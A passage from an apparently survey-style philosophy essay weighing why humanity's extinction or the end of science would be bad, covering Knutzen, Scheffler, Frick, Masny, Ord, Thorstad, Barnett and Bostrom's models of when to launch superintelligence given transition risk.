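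Scheffler explains the attitude differently from Knutzen. He thinks that valuing something nearly always involves wanting it to last, and that people take part in traditions so that what they value can outlive them. In his later book *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he argues that some of our strongest reasons to care about humanity's future come from these existing attachments rather than from a duty to promote the good. Knutzen points out that people who only wanted to preserve what they already valued might as well hope for a culture that never changed. Scientists attached to discovery would want it to continue, but only because they happened to be attached to it.

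In a review of the later book, Greaves doubts that attachments can justify our concern for the future. If we say we should care about future generations because we love humanity, we still have to explain why we should love humanity, which is much the same question. Scheffler can reply that valuing something is more than liking it, because it includes believing that the thing is valuable and feeling that one's emotions about it are deserved. But then much of the justification seems to come from the thing's actual value, and Greaves suspects that the account ends up close to the ordinary view that future people matter. This objection applies less to Knutzen, who thinks that understanding nature is good whether or not anyone is attached to it.

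Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, finds the value in humanity itself. He contrasts two reasons for ensuring its long-term survival. One is that we should maximize the number of happy lives, other things equal. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and the right response to that value is to sustain humanity. On the second view, as with Finneron-Burns's forest, one can want humanity to last without wanting as many people as possible. It therefore suits people who are neutral about adding happy lives but still think extinction is bad.

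On Knutzen's view, it would be a great loss if the survivors of Parfit's smaller war farmed for a million years without resuming research, even if they were perfectly content. For Scheffler, it would be a loss to people who now care about science and want it to last, though the farmers might have no reason to mind. Frick could say that most of what matters had survived, since the farmers would be human beings who could speak, reason and make art. He counts scientific knowledge among the capacities that make humanity valuable, so he might think something was missing, but his view does not require science to progress.

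### A pattern of lights that nobody sees

Knutzen himself raises the objection that science may have no point if it makes nobody better off. If people across a continent held up lights to form a pattern that would look beautiful from space, but nobody was there to see it and the people holding the lights got nothing out of it, the exercise would plainly be pointless. Perhaps a long series of discoveries that never improved anyone's life would be equally pointless, however impressive the pattern they made.

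Knutzen has some sympathy with this but thinks the comparison fails. The people with the lights have no worthwhile goal, whereas scientists are trying to understand nature. Scientists can also achieve something together, find meaning in taking part, and care about how the work turns out. He adds that anyone who insists an activity is pointless unless it increases welfare has assumed that only welfare matters, which is the claim in dispute.

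The second part of this reply shows only that the objection is not a proof. The first part is stronger, but it depends on people taking part in science and understanding at least some of it. The less anybody understands, the more science resembles the lights. It would be hard to say why a discovery was worth making if it sat in an archive that nobody would ever read. Whether research by machines would have this value is a further question, and Knutzen's own description of progress has future human beings carrying the baton forward.

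He also denies that his view requires anything mysterious. A runner can want her team to win without believing that the team is a being with interests. Similarly, someone can want humanity to understand nature without treating humanity as a person or believing, as Hegel did, that history has a grand purpose. The value is impersonal only in that it doesn't depend on which people do the work or whether any particular one of them finds it meaningful.

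### Whose project it is, and what happens when it ends

An anonymous reviewer asked Knutzen whose business is unfinished, since for much of history science belonged to privileged groups in a few cultures, who sometimes pursued it at the expense of other people's worthwhile projects. Knutzen replies that "humanity's business" is shorthand for whatever human projects are of the right kind, and that science is only his example. He thinks a project can be worth finishing even if not everyone shares it, and that science has very wide appeal and is open to all, at least in aspiration. He says that deciding between worthwhile projects when they conflict is a question of justice, which he leaves aside.

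This answer is reasonable if the question is whether to regret that science will stop, but less adequate if some people want to endanger others for the sake of science. A farmer with no interest in cosmology can accept that cosmology is worthwhile and still object to being put at risk for it.

Knutzen's view also implies that unfinished business would give no reason against extinction if humanity had completed all its projects, or had never begun any with a goal. He admits that the view would be very implausible as a complete account of why extinction is bad, but he offers it as only part of one. Killing people after the last discovery would still be wrong for the usual reasons.

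Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, thinks that Knutzen concedes too much. If meaning works for humanity as Wolf says it works for individuals, it can come from art and from improving people's lives as well as from science. People can keep making art after they finish the Sagrada Família, the Barcelona church begun more than 140 years ago. Even after countries outlaw slavery, people have to keep enforcing the law. Because projects like these need never end, they can keep giving us reasons to continue.

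Masny also considers a humanity that has never started anything worthwhile and simply drifts. Wolf thinks that a person living a meaningless life has a reason to change it, and by analogy a drifting humanity would have a reason to begin a worthwhile project. Extinction would take away that chance. Including this case makes the view more plausible, but it no longer matters much whether humanity has unfinished business. Masny accepts that reasons based on meaning then look much like reasons based on welfare, since in both cases extinction is bad because it prevents a good future. Someone who shared Bennett's feeling that the story shouldn't stop halfway might think this leaves out what was distinctive about that feeling.

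### Weighing knowledge against killing

Knutzen argues that we have some reason to prefer a future with more cultural achievement, and that this reason would be real even if welfare considerations almost always outweighed it. He doesn't infer that science is worth some number of lives because it is worth continuing for its own sake. He gives nonmoral goods priority in explaining why humanity should continue, but not over what we owe to people who already exist. In his choice between futures, the shorter one contains fewer people, but nobody has to kill anyone to bring it about.

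The difference between valuing something and being allowed to kill for it also arises elsewhere in ethics. Hurka notes that many philosophers think it wrong to kill one innocent person even to save five others. Some say this is because we have a duty to promote and preserve life, and a separate, stronger duty not to destroy it. If a gain of four lives does not justify a killing, a gain in physics is unlikely to justify one. Hurka adds that there can be similar duties not to destroy other goods, including knowledge. Burning the only copy of a great scientific work might then be worse than failing to write one. But someone who holds back research to protect people destroys no existing knowledge, and would go against only the weaker duty to promote it.

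Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, recognize no such barrier. A consequentialist who was also a perfectionist would have to weigh the knowledge that people might gain against everything they might lose. Even if knowledge were the only good, killing everyone would at first be a great loss, since Hurka counts every person's knowledge and eight billion people know a great deal. But the knowledge of all future generations could be greater still, and then the total might in principle favour sacrificing people now. Few perfectionists would go that far, because they also value the lives, pleasures and friendships of existing people. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the largest risk of catastrophe someone would accept in return for answers to humanity's greatest questions, and one can ask perfectionists what theirs is.

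Knutzen's version supports such sacrifices less than one might expect, because he regards the value of completing science as bounded, however many future people there are. That value could still be large, and the limit is less clear if Masny is right that art and moral projects also count and never end. But Masny also notes that Wolf thinks of meaning as something to have enough of, not necessarily to maximize, and that the same may be true of humanity.

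Masny compares a future in which people complete science in fifty years with one in which they take five thousand. Billions of equally engaged people take part in both. He thinks the two futures plausibly have equal collective meaning. If so, someone who values science only as a project to be completed gains nothing by risking everyone's life to make the same discoveries sooner, unless waiting would make people less likely ever to make them.

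## The view that future generations outweigh both

Longtermists, like Masny, are in no hurry to finish science, but for a different reason. They think that most of the people who will ever live have probably not been born yet, and they value science mainly for what it can do for those people. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, gives a reason for looking beyond the death toll of extinction. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon, but extinction seems different because nobody outlives the people who die.

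### The cost of a second's delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimates how many lives humanity loses by not having settled space yet. He considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumes it contains about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. A century contains about three billion seconds, so if a life lasts a century, humanity loses more than ten trillion lives for every second of delay.

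Bostrom's larger estimate includes people whose minds run on computers. He assumes that a civilization could use the energy of one star to perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. One star could then run 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸, or about 10²⁹ lives for every second of delay. Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge. He also assumes that these lives would be worth living, which he considers a weak assumption about a civilization advanced enough to settle other stars.

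This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, since an invention that brought settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. But Bostrom draws a different conclusion, because humanity might die out before it settles anything. Suppose the settled region would stay habitable for a billion years and be equally valuable in each of them. A delay of one year loses a billionth of that value. Raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point gains a hundredth of it:

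0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

Lowering extinction risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of at least ten million years. The exact figure is higher because delay loses nothing in the cases where humanity would have died out anyway. If the chance of success rises from 50% to 51%, for example, the delay could be as long as 19.6 million years. By the same arithmetic, waiting fifty years to launch advanced AI would be worthwhile if it lowered extinction risk by more than about one in twenty million. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's priority number "one, two, three and four".

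Bostrom says the argument also works for non-utilitarians who value friendship, noble character or beauty, provided that they add up these goods across lives and don't give much less weight to those that come later. It works less well for goods whose total value is limited, such as the value Knutzen sees in completing science.

Bostrom treats the person-affecting view separately. If nobody alive today will live to see other stars settled, sudden extinction would shorten existing people's lives by about forty years on average. He calls that a large disaster, but comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. However, he thinks it would be overconfident to give less than a 1% chance to breakthroughs that let some living people survive long enough to benefit. Those people need the technology to arrive before they die, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance speed against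 safety. Bostrom returned to this problem in 2026.

### Two ways for the future to end

Bostrom argues that safety matters more than speed, but he still counts speed as good. Ord (2024), in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, asks whether speed is good at all. He draws quality of life over time as a curve that generally rises. If every kind of progress were suddenly a year ahead, the whole curve would shift one year to the left, and people would be better off at most later dates. This is the usual economic case for progress, but Ord objects that it leaves out when the curve ends.

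Something outside human control, such as an asteroid or the death of the sun, might determine when humanity ends. Advancing progress by a year would then replace a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final quality, which could be much higher. Or progress itself might cause the end, for instance through a weapon so destructive and easy to make that everyone dies soon after its invention. In that case, advancing progress by a year also brings the end a year sooner. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

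Imagine a future of only five years, in which quality of life starts at 1 and rises by 1 each year.

| Case | Quality of life in each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 |
| One year ahead, fixed end date | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 20 |
| One year ahead, end comes a year sooner | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 14 |

With a fixed end date, people lose the year worth 1 and gain a year worth 6, so the total rises by 5. If progress also brings the end forward, they lose the year worth 1 and gain nothing. Ord gives the general formulas in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. In these, *v*₀ is the value of a year now, *v*ₑ is the value of a year at the end, and *t* is the number of years by which progress moves ahead. Total value changes by about (*v*ₑ − *v*₀) × *t* with a fixed end date, and by about −*v*₀ × *t* if progress brings the end forward. For a delay, the signs reverse.

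Ord does not say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. He suggests a way to rescue the case for it. Suppose the final years would be ten times as good as the present. Being a year ahead then gains 9 units if the end date is fixed and loses 1 if it isn't. A 10% chance of a fixed end date is enough to break even, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1.

The blog post *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* develops this reply. It argues that a civilization that lasts until an outside event ends it has probably spread across many worlds and governed itself wisely, so its final years are likely to be very good. One that destroys itself was probably more fragile and had less to lose. The author accepts that slowing down could still be better if self-destruction is much more likely, for example if it is 15 times as likely as an outside ending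 and the futures ended by outside events are only 10 times as valuable. He still leans towards progress, except for technologies that are clearly dangerous.

The model greatly simplifies risk. A year's faster progress might let humanity skip a year of its present dangers, and Ord notes that this could make the change good even if every later danger arrived sooner. Real progress is also uneven. If faster progress across the board would be bad but faster moral and institutional progress would be good, the remaining kinds must be worse than average. Although Ord describes himself as an advocate for progress, he says this might be a reason to delay scientific progress.

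### A lost year of science and the end of science

For longtermists, a pause in science is a far smaller loss than the end of science. Suppose civilization lasts a million years, and quality of life climbs from 1 today to 100 within a few centuries and then stays there. The total is nearly 100 million. If everyone stopped research for a year and then resumed, with the end date fixed, people would have one more year at 1 and one fewer at 100. The loss of 99 is about a millionth of the total. Ord gets the same ratio for a million-year future, and thinks that improving our chance of survival by one in a million looks much easier than advancing all progress by a year.

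If research stopped permanently and quality of life stayed at 1, the total would be one million, a loss of 99%. That is almost as bad as extinction. Ord's doubts about faster progress don't support a permanent stop, because he compares progress now with the same progress slightly later, and he allows that progress may be much better than stasis.

Most of the loss is what later people would lack, such as medicine, protection from natural disasters, and the chance to live anywhere but Earth. If the survivors of Parfit's smaller war and their descendants farmed forever, and Earth could support ten billion people, the population would be a ten-trillionth of the 10²³ people in Bostrom's lower estimate. A longtermist could consider this a catastrophe even if every farmer was happy and nobody cared about physics.

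Ord's framework can also count knowledge as valuable in itself, so it can accommodate Sidgwick's ideal goods. Even then, a pause would lose little, because when one person fails to make a discovery, someone else usually makes it later. For this reason, Ord says that an early discovery is usually a temporary benefit. A few losses would be permanent, such as a language that dies out before any linguist records it.

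### How large and how predictable the future is

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that more happy lives make the world better, but disputes the numbers. Many longtermists think humanity has about a 15% to 20% chance of existential catastrophe this century. If the chance were 20% in every century, humanity would be unlikely to last long. The philosopher William MacAskill has described a future of 500 million years with ten billion people in each century, or 50 quadrillion lives. At that constant risk, the expected number of lives is 40 billion.

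This greatly changes how much delay a reduction in risk can justify. If humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to last about 10,000 years, and lowering the risk by one percentage point justifies roughly a century of delay. At 20% per century, the same reduction justifies about five years. A ten-year pause in AI development that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then not be worthwhile, because humanity would have about a 2% chance of dying from something else during the pause. So high estimates of risk, which people usually give as reasons to care about extinction, make preventing any particular catastrophe less valuable unless the risk later falls.

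Many longtermists believe that extinction risk will fall. They think we live in a "time of perils", after which humanity will be much safer, perhaps because it has spread so widely that no single disaster can reach everyone. Thorstad doubts this and points out how much cooperation between generations it would take. If one generation runs a 10% risk and the average is to be one in a million, 100,000 generations would have to run no risk. A longtermist can reply that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable. With even a 1% chance of a billion-year future, humanity's expected lifespan is ten million years, and reducing risk by one percentage point is worth about 100,000 years of delay. This reply is strong if 1% is a reasonable estimate, but it is hard to know what evidence could show that it is.

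Thorstad also thinks that longtermists confuse the number of people a planet could support with the number likely to live there. Women had more than five children on average in 1965 and have about 2.3 now. By one projection, only another 20 to 30 billion people would ever be born if the average settled at 1.66, even without a catastrophe. Groups with high birth rates might eventually reverse the decline, although their birth rates are falling too. Digital minds would be a more important exception, because people could program them to value expansion. Thorstad observes that this could lead longtermists to put the safety of digital populations ahead of the safety of future humans, and leaves readers to judge that implication.

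Thorstad raises a separate problem in *The scope of longtermism*, arguing that the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to foresee. Hiroshima and Nagasaki, for example, had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. The Roman destruction of Carthage probably did have lasting effects, but even now nobody can say whether they were good or bad overall. When good and bad possibilities are about equally likely, they largely cancel out in the expected value. People also choose among the few options they have thought of, which seldom include the rare action that would reliably improve the distant future.

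These arguments count more against speeding up science than against preventing extinction. A year's advance might fade, or lead to a cure or a weapon, whereas extinction is permanent. Thorstad treats protection from asteroids as a possible exception. Since the 1990s, a group of projects called the Space Guard Survey has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. He grants for the sake of argument that its long-term benefits could have made it the best choice available to the US Congress. The effects of trying to prevent an AI catastrophe may be harder to predict. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, but nobody has a comparable method for predicting whether a particular delay or law would make AI safer.

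### Whether more happy people make the world better

Bostrom's argument starts from the premise that it is a loss when happy people never come into existence, and it fails without that premise. The intuition of neutrality, which denies this, is usually stated in a line from the philosopher Jan Narveson that Broome (2005) quotes: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome says we count the good and harm that a new child brings to other people, but not the goodness of her own life.

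The intuition is hard to turn into a consistent theory. Suppose a couple could have no child, have a child whose life will be good, or have the same child with a better life because of a cheap vaccine. Neutrality seems to make each of the last two options as good as the first. The two would then be equally good, but the life with the vaccine is plainly better. A defender can avoid the contradiction by saying that having a child is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as having none, but this leaves many choices without a best option. Broome shares the intuition but came to think we must give it up.

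*Puzzles for Everyone*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that neutrality makes a future utopia no better than a barren rock. Defenders of neutrality can reply that nobody on a barren rock is missing anything. This will sound like a restatement of the problem to someone who already thinks the utopia would be better. The essay adds that rejecting neutrality doesn't commit anyone to total utilitarianism, because one can give new happy lives some value without simply adding up welfare.

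Some of these other theories may still give great weight to the size of the future. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine ten billion people, each with a welfare of 1, and a choice between doubling their welfare and adding any number of people with a welfare of 1.5. A total utilitarian prefers adding people if enough can be added. An average utilitarian, who wants the highest average welfare, would always prefer doubling if no one else existed. But the world also contains animals, past people and perhaps aliens. If 10¹⁵ of them have a welfare of 0, doubling raises the overall average to about 0.00002, while adding a trillion people raises it to about 0.0015. So average utilitarians, too, may have strong reason to prevent extinction, although much depends on which animals count and how well their lives go.

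Neutrality also applies less to the end of science than to the end of humanity. It concerns whether there should be more people, so someone who accepts it could still regret a permanent stall that left thousands of generations without good medicine. Different people might be born if research continued, so it would be hard to say that the stall harmed any particular person. But many people would still think it matters that whoever is born lives well.

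### Letting living people die for the unborn

Matthew Barnett favours faster AI development because he expects it to save billions of lives through medicine. He says he would reject longtermism even if he thought the risks of going faster were higher. In comments on the forum LessWrong, he argues that if each potential person has significant moral weight, more than 10²³ of them will always outweigh everyone now alive. Existing people would then count for almost nothing, which he calls "ghastly".

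A total utilitarian who expected 10²³ future lives would let eight billion people die of diseases that AI could have cured if the delay reduced the risk of extinction by one in ten trillion, because eight billion is less than a ten-trillionth of 10²³. Even if each future person counted for only a millionth as much as a living one, future people would together still count for as much as 10¹⁷ living people.

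Longtermists can say that they count a living person exactly as much as a future one, but Barnett objects that equal counting is what makes the deaths of living people seem negligible. Thorstad's lower estimates of the future population offer a better answer. If only 25 billion more people will ever be born, those alive now are about a quarter of everyone who will live from now on, so their deaths can't be negligible. But a longtermist who gives this answer must also give up most of the argument for accepting very long delays.

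Another reply is that a theory of which outcomes are best doesn't settle what we may do to people. Ord says that his framework doesn't cover personal freedoms or unbreakable rules. Someone could therefore think that losing the future would be far worse than eight billion deaths and still hold that nobody may kill people to prevent that loss. Such rules are usually stricter about killing than about letting die, so they protect people from a dangerous AI more than from a delay in medical research. Barnett denies that a delay imposed by law merely lets people die. He thinks a government that forcibly stops companies from finding a cure harms the patients, just as someone would by holding a gun to a surgeon's head.

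Barnett also doubts that most people are longtermists. He cites falling birth rates and the answers to the plain version of Schubert and colleagues' question, although the answers about a very good future suggest the opposite. People who care little about distant generations still have a reason to care about safety, because an AI that caused human extinction would kill them and their families too. Barnett accepts that his case for speed depends largely on that risk being low.

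## The view that living people should accept risk for faster medical science

Barnett relies on a low risk of catastrophe, but people alive now might have reason to launch advanced AI even if the risk were high. Bostrom argues for this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), assuming that only the interests of existing people count. He makes this assumption to see what follows and doesn't claim that it is the right way to settle the question overall. His 2003 paper, by contrast, could justify delays of millions of years for the sake of future generations.

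Science matters in this argument only because it keeps people alive and well, so anything else that did as much for people's health would be worth just as much. Bostrom expects that superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing, for instance by regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's patients have lost, and that it could help prevent wars and pandemics. He gives no value in his calculations to finding out how the universe began.

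Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers do. Without the operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation could kill him at once or give him many more years in better health. Unlike a roulette player, who can avoid the danger by not playing, the patient is at risk with or without the operation, and so are people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or 62 million a year. Bostrom responds to the warning that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. If nobody builds it, other people will replace those who die. This doesn't affect his calculation, but some of his critics think it matters a great deal.

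### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, he assumes, medicine will keep everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). Let *x* be the transition risk, here the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

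(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. At a risk of exactly 97%, people can expect 42 more years if they launch and 40 if they don't.

The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after.

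| Remaining years after a successful launch | Life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

*Highest transition risk at which launching now still raises quality-adjusted life expectancy.*

In the second row, AI adds only 20 years to the average life, perhaps because ageing turns out to be hard to stop. The threshold then falls to one third, unless life also gets much better.

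These figures are for the chance that everyone dies, which differs from the chance that AI has bad goals. Bostrom thinks some people might survive an AI with bad goals, so the tolerable chance of building one could be higher still.

### How long to wait

A patient can postpone an operation until a better surgeon is available, and people can postpone superintelligence while researchers make it safer. Suppose the transition risk starts at *p*₀ and falls by the same fraction every year. If *r* is the continuous rate of that fall (about 0.105 for a 10% yearly reduction), then the expected number of remaining years with a launch at time *t* is

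*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best launch date:

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

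If the result is negative, the best date is now. This means people should launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*). When safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, that level is about 19%. Another year of research at that point would lower the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. But each person would also have a 2.5% chance of dying during the year and missing a launch with an 81% chance of success. That is a loss of about 2 points, slightly more than the gain, so waiting is no longer worthwhile.

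| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

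*Best delay for existing people. Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, but his formula gives 31.4, as a reader pointed out.*

Both very fast and very slow safety research favour an early launch. If the risk falls by 90% a year, a couple of years are enough to remove nearly all of it. If it falls by 0.1% a year, most people who wait will die of other causes before the launch becomes much safer. Long delays are best when the risk is very high and research makes slow but useful progress. If the risk is 99% and research makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch.

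The short delays depend heavily on how the model treats ordinary deaths. It gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, because that produces an average of 40 remaining years. With eight billion people, that means about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Real deaths come mostly in old age, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. With the actual death rate of about 0.8% in the same formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about eleven years rather than eight months. Accounting for existing people growing older would make it slightly shorter, but still far longer than in the table.

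### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in several ways, one of which is to count future years for less than present ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now is worth about a twentieth of a year now, so most of the 1,400 years count for very little. The highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never then falls from 97% to about 44%. People who discount their future this way have much less reason to gamble on a very long life, though many philosophers think it irrational to care less about a year of one's life merely because it is later.

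A better life after the launch has the opposite effect, but only up to a point. Even if life would become infinitely good, with the same discount rate and a 10% yearly fall in risk, people should still wait if the risk is above about 34%, because waiting improves their chances of reaching that life. Discounting can also become a reason to launch sooner if life afterward would be much better, since impatient people want the improvement soon.

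Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, so Bostrom also considers people who value each extra year less than the one before. He takes the size of this effect from health economics research. This adjustment lengthens the delays again, but only slightly.

| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 80%, falling 1% a year |
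|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| Each extra year worth less than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

In the middle column, even the cautious people in the last row launch after 8.4 years, when there is still a 21% chance that everyone will die.

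### Fast development and a short pause

Safety research may not progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects researchers to learn much faster once they have a superintelligence to study and to help with their work, then more slowly as they run out of easy problems. He sums up the implication as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach superintelligence quickly and then be ready to pause before they deploy it widely.

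In one of his scenarios, the capability arrives in five years, and until then the risk falls by 5% a year. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. If launching today would carry a 50% risk, the best pause after the capability arrives lasts 1.3 years, until the rapid progress ends, and leaves a risk of about 20%. If people could also choose when the capability arrives, the best choice in the model would be to have it now and launch in 1.3 years. The risk would then be about 26%, six percentage points higher, but the benefits would come five years sooner.

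Bostrom uses these rates as illustrations and doesn't derive them from data. If researchers learned less from the finished system than he expects, there would be less reason to hurry towards it. He also assumes that developers can pause once they have something extremely valuable and that their competitors will let them.

Safety tests would make the pause more useful because people could launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones. Bostrom models rather weak tests that a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. When people don't know how dangerous the system is, adding these tests to the same scenario lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%.

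He also warns that a badly designed pause could make things worse. If it came too early, people might conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause later. Developers might move their work into secret or military projects. Better computer chips might accumulate during the pause and make progress dangerously sudden afterward. A temporary ban might also become permanent. Bostrom sees fewer of these dangers if a leading company slows down on its own, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up. However, he thinks the leading companies are only months apart. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

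### The old and the young

The best launch date also differs from person to person. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, then under the basic formula a person with five years left to live should want to launch immediately, while a person with sixty should want to wait nearly 13 years. People who are poor or in pain have less to lose than people who are comfortable, and may have more to gain.

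Bostrom thinks the case for speed is stronger if we give extra weight to the worst off, because the old and the sick can't wait for better odds. One could reply that the young should get priority, because someone who has lived for 70 years has had a full life and a child killed by AI has not. The best delay would then be much longer. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people undervalue extra years in old age only when they imagine being ill or lonely. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

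### Whether a delay harms the sick

Barnett goes further than Bostrom and considers a legally imposed pause a serious harm to billions of living people, including the parents and friends of those who call for it. He compares such a pause to holding a gun to a surgeon's head. He thinks speeding up AI could be the better way to save lives even if it slightly raised the risk of extinction.

Barnett's opponents reply that the disease kills the patient, and that nobody has a right to discoveries scientists have yet to make. On their view, a factory that gives people cancer harms them, but an official who turns down a research grant does not. Barnett could agree about the grant, since he objects to the use of force.

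However, an ordinary operation endangers only the patient. If a surgeon's equipment had a one in ten chance of blowing up the city, the police could stop the operation without wronging the patient, although his death would still be a terrible loss. So whether Barnett is right about a pause depends on how much it would reduce the danger. If superintelligence would prevent every death from the day of its launch, a one-year delay would result in about 62 million deaths, or 0.8% of the world's population. The delay would then save more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it lowered the transition risk by more than 0.8 percentage points. Barnett thinks the whole risk is low, so he can doubt that a pause would reduce it by that much. Someone who thinks another year of research would cut the risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, should want the delay even if they give no weight to future generations.

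### Killing some people so that others live longer

Bostrom has said that it would be highly misleading to read the 97% threshold as a risk he considers acceptable, because the simple model shows only when launching raises life expectancy and leaves out how people value extra years and how the benefits are spread. That is a fair reply about the 97%, but launching is also the better choice in his later models at risks of 20% or more.

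According to a footnote in the paper, the risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. One critic therefore imagines an AI that is certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average is again 42 years, so the bargain is acceptable under the simple model, but most people would find it monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer it to a 97% chance that AI kills everyone, because it leaves 240 million survivors who can have children. The critic concludes that if we reject the bargain, we should reject the gamble too.

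Bostrom answered that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. He added that the bargain leaves some people dead and others alive for centuries, while in the gamble everyone shares the same fate. That difference in equality is real, but his first point is less convincing. Whoever launches a superintelligence, such as a company that knowingly takes a 20% chance of killing everyone, is doing more than allowing progress to continue.

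### If ageing is not cured, or not for everyone

The argument depends on superintelligence ending ageing, but not on this happening quickly. If the treatments took twenty years to arrive after a successful launch, about 40% of people would die in the meantime under the model's death rate, but the average person would still gain centuries. The risk threshold for launching now rather than never would fall only from 97% to 95%. Whether the treatments come at all matters much more. If AI added just 20 years to the average life, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year would rise from eight months to about eleven years.

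Who gets the treatment also matters. If only one person in ten received it, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the threshold would still be 77%, but nine people in ten would have taken the risk for nothing. Some critics add that a few powerful people might control the AI and force everyone else into servitude, an outcome that could be worse than death and that Bostrom's models don't include.

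Ageing research might also succeed without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that this would make a longer wait sensible. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might be best to wait fifty years, since most people alive now would still be there for the launch. Critics complain that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although a breakthrough could change his conclusion completely. In reply to comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that longevity medicine has made slow progress so far but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He takes this as another reason to pause late, after AI has had time to help. It is also a reason to use existing AI for medicine before taking a much bigger risk with the next system.

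### What existing people want

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that most people want more than a long and good life. They also want their children to be happy, the world to continue, and their surroundings to make sense to them. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thinks AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better. He leaves the wish for the world to continue for a future analysis of existential risk. But people alive now have this wish, so an account of their interests that omits it is incomplete.

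Even a modest concern for later generations can lengthen the optimal delay before superintelligence. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model on the assumption that existing people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the optimal delay rises from eight months to eleven years, by which time the risk is about 6%. Existing people can then expect to live another 1,008 years on average, compared with 1,120 under the delay that is best for them alone. If they would give up half of their life expectancy, the optimal delay is at least 28 years in every case the reader tested.

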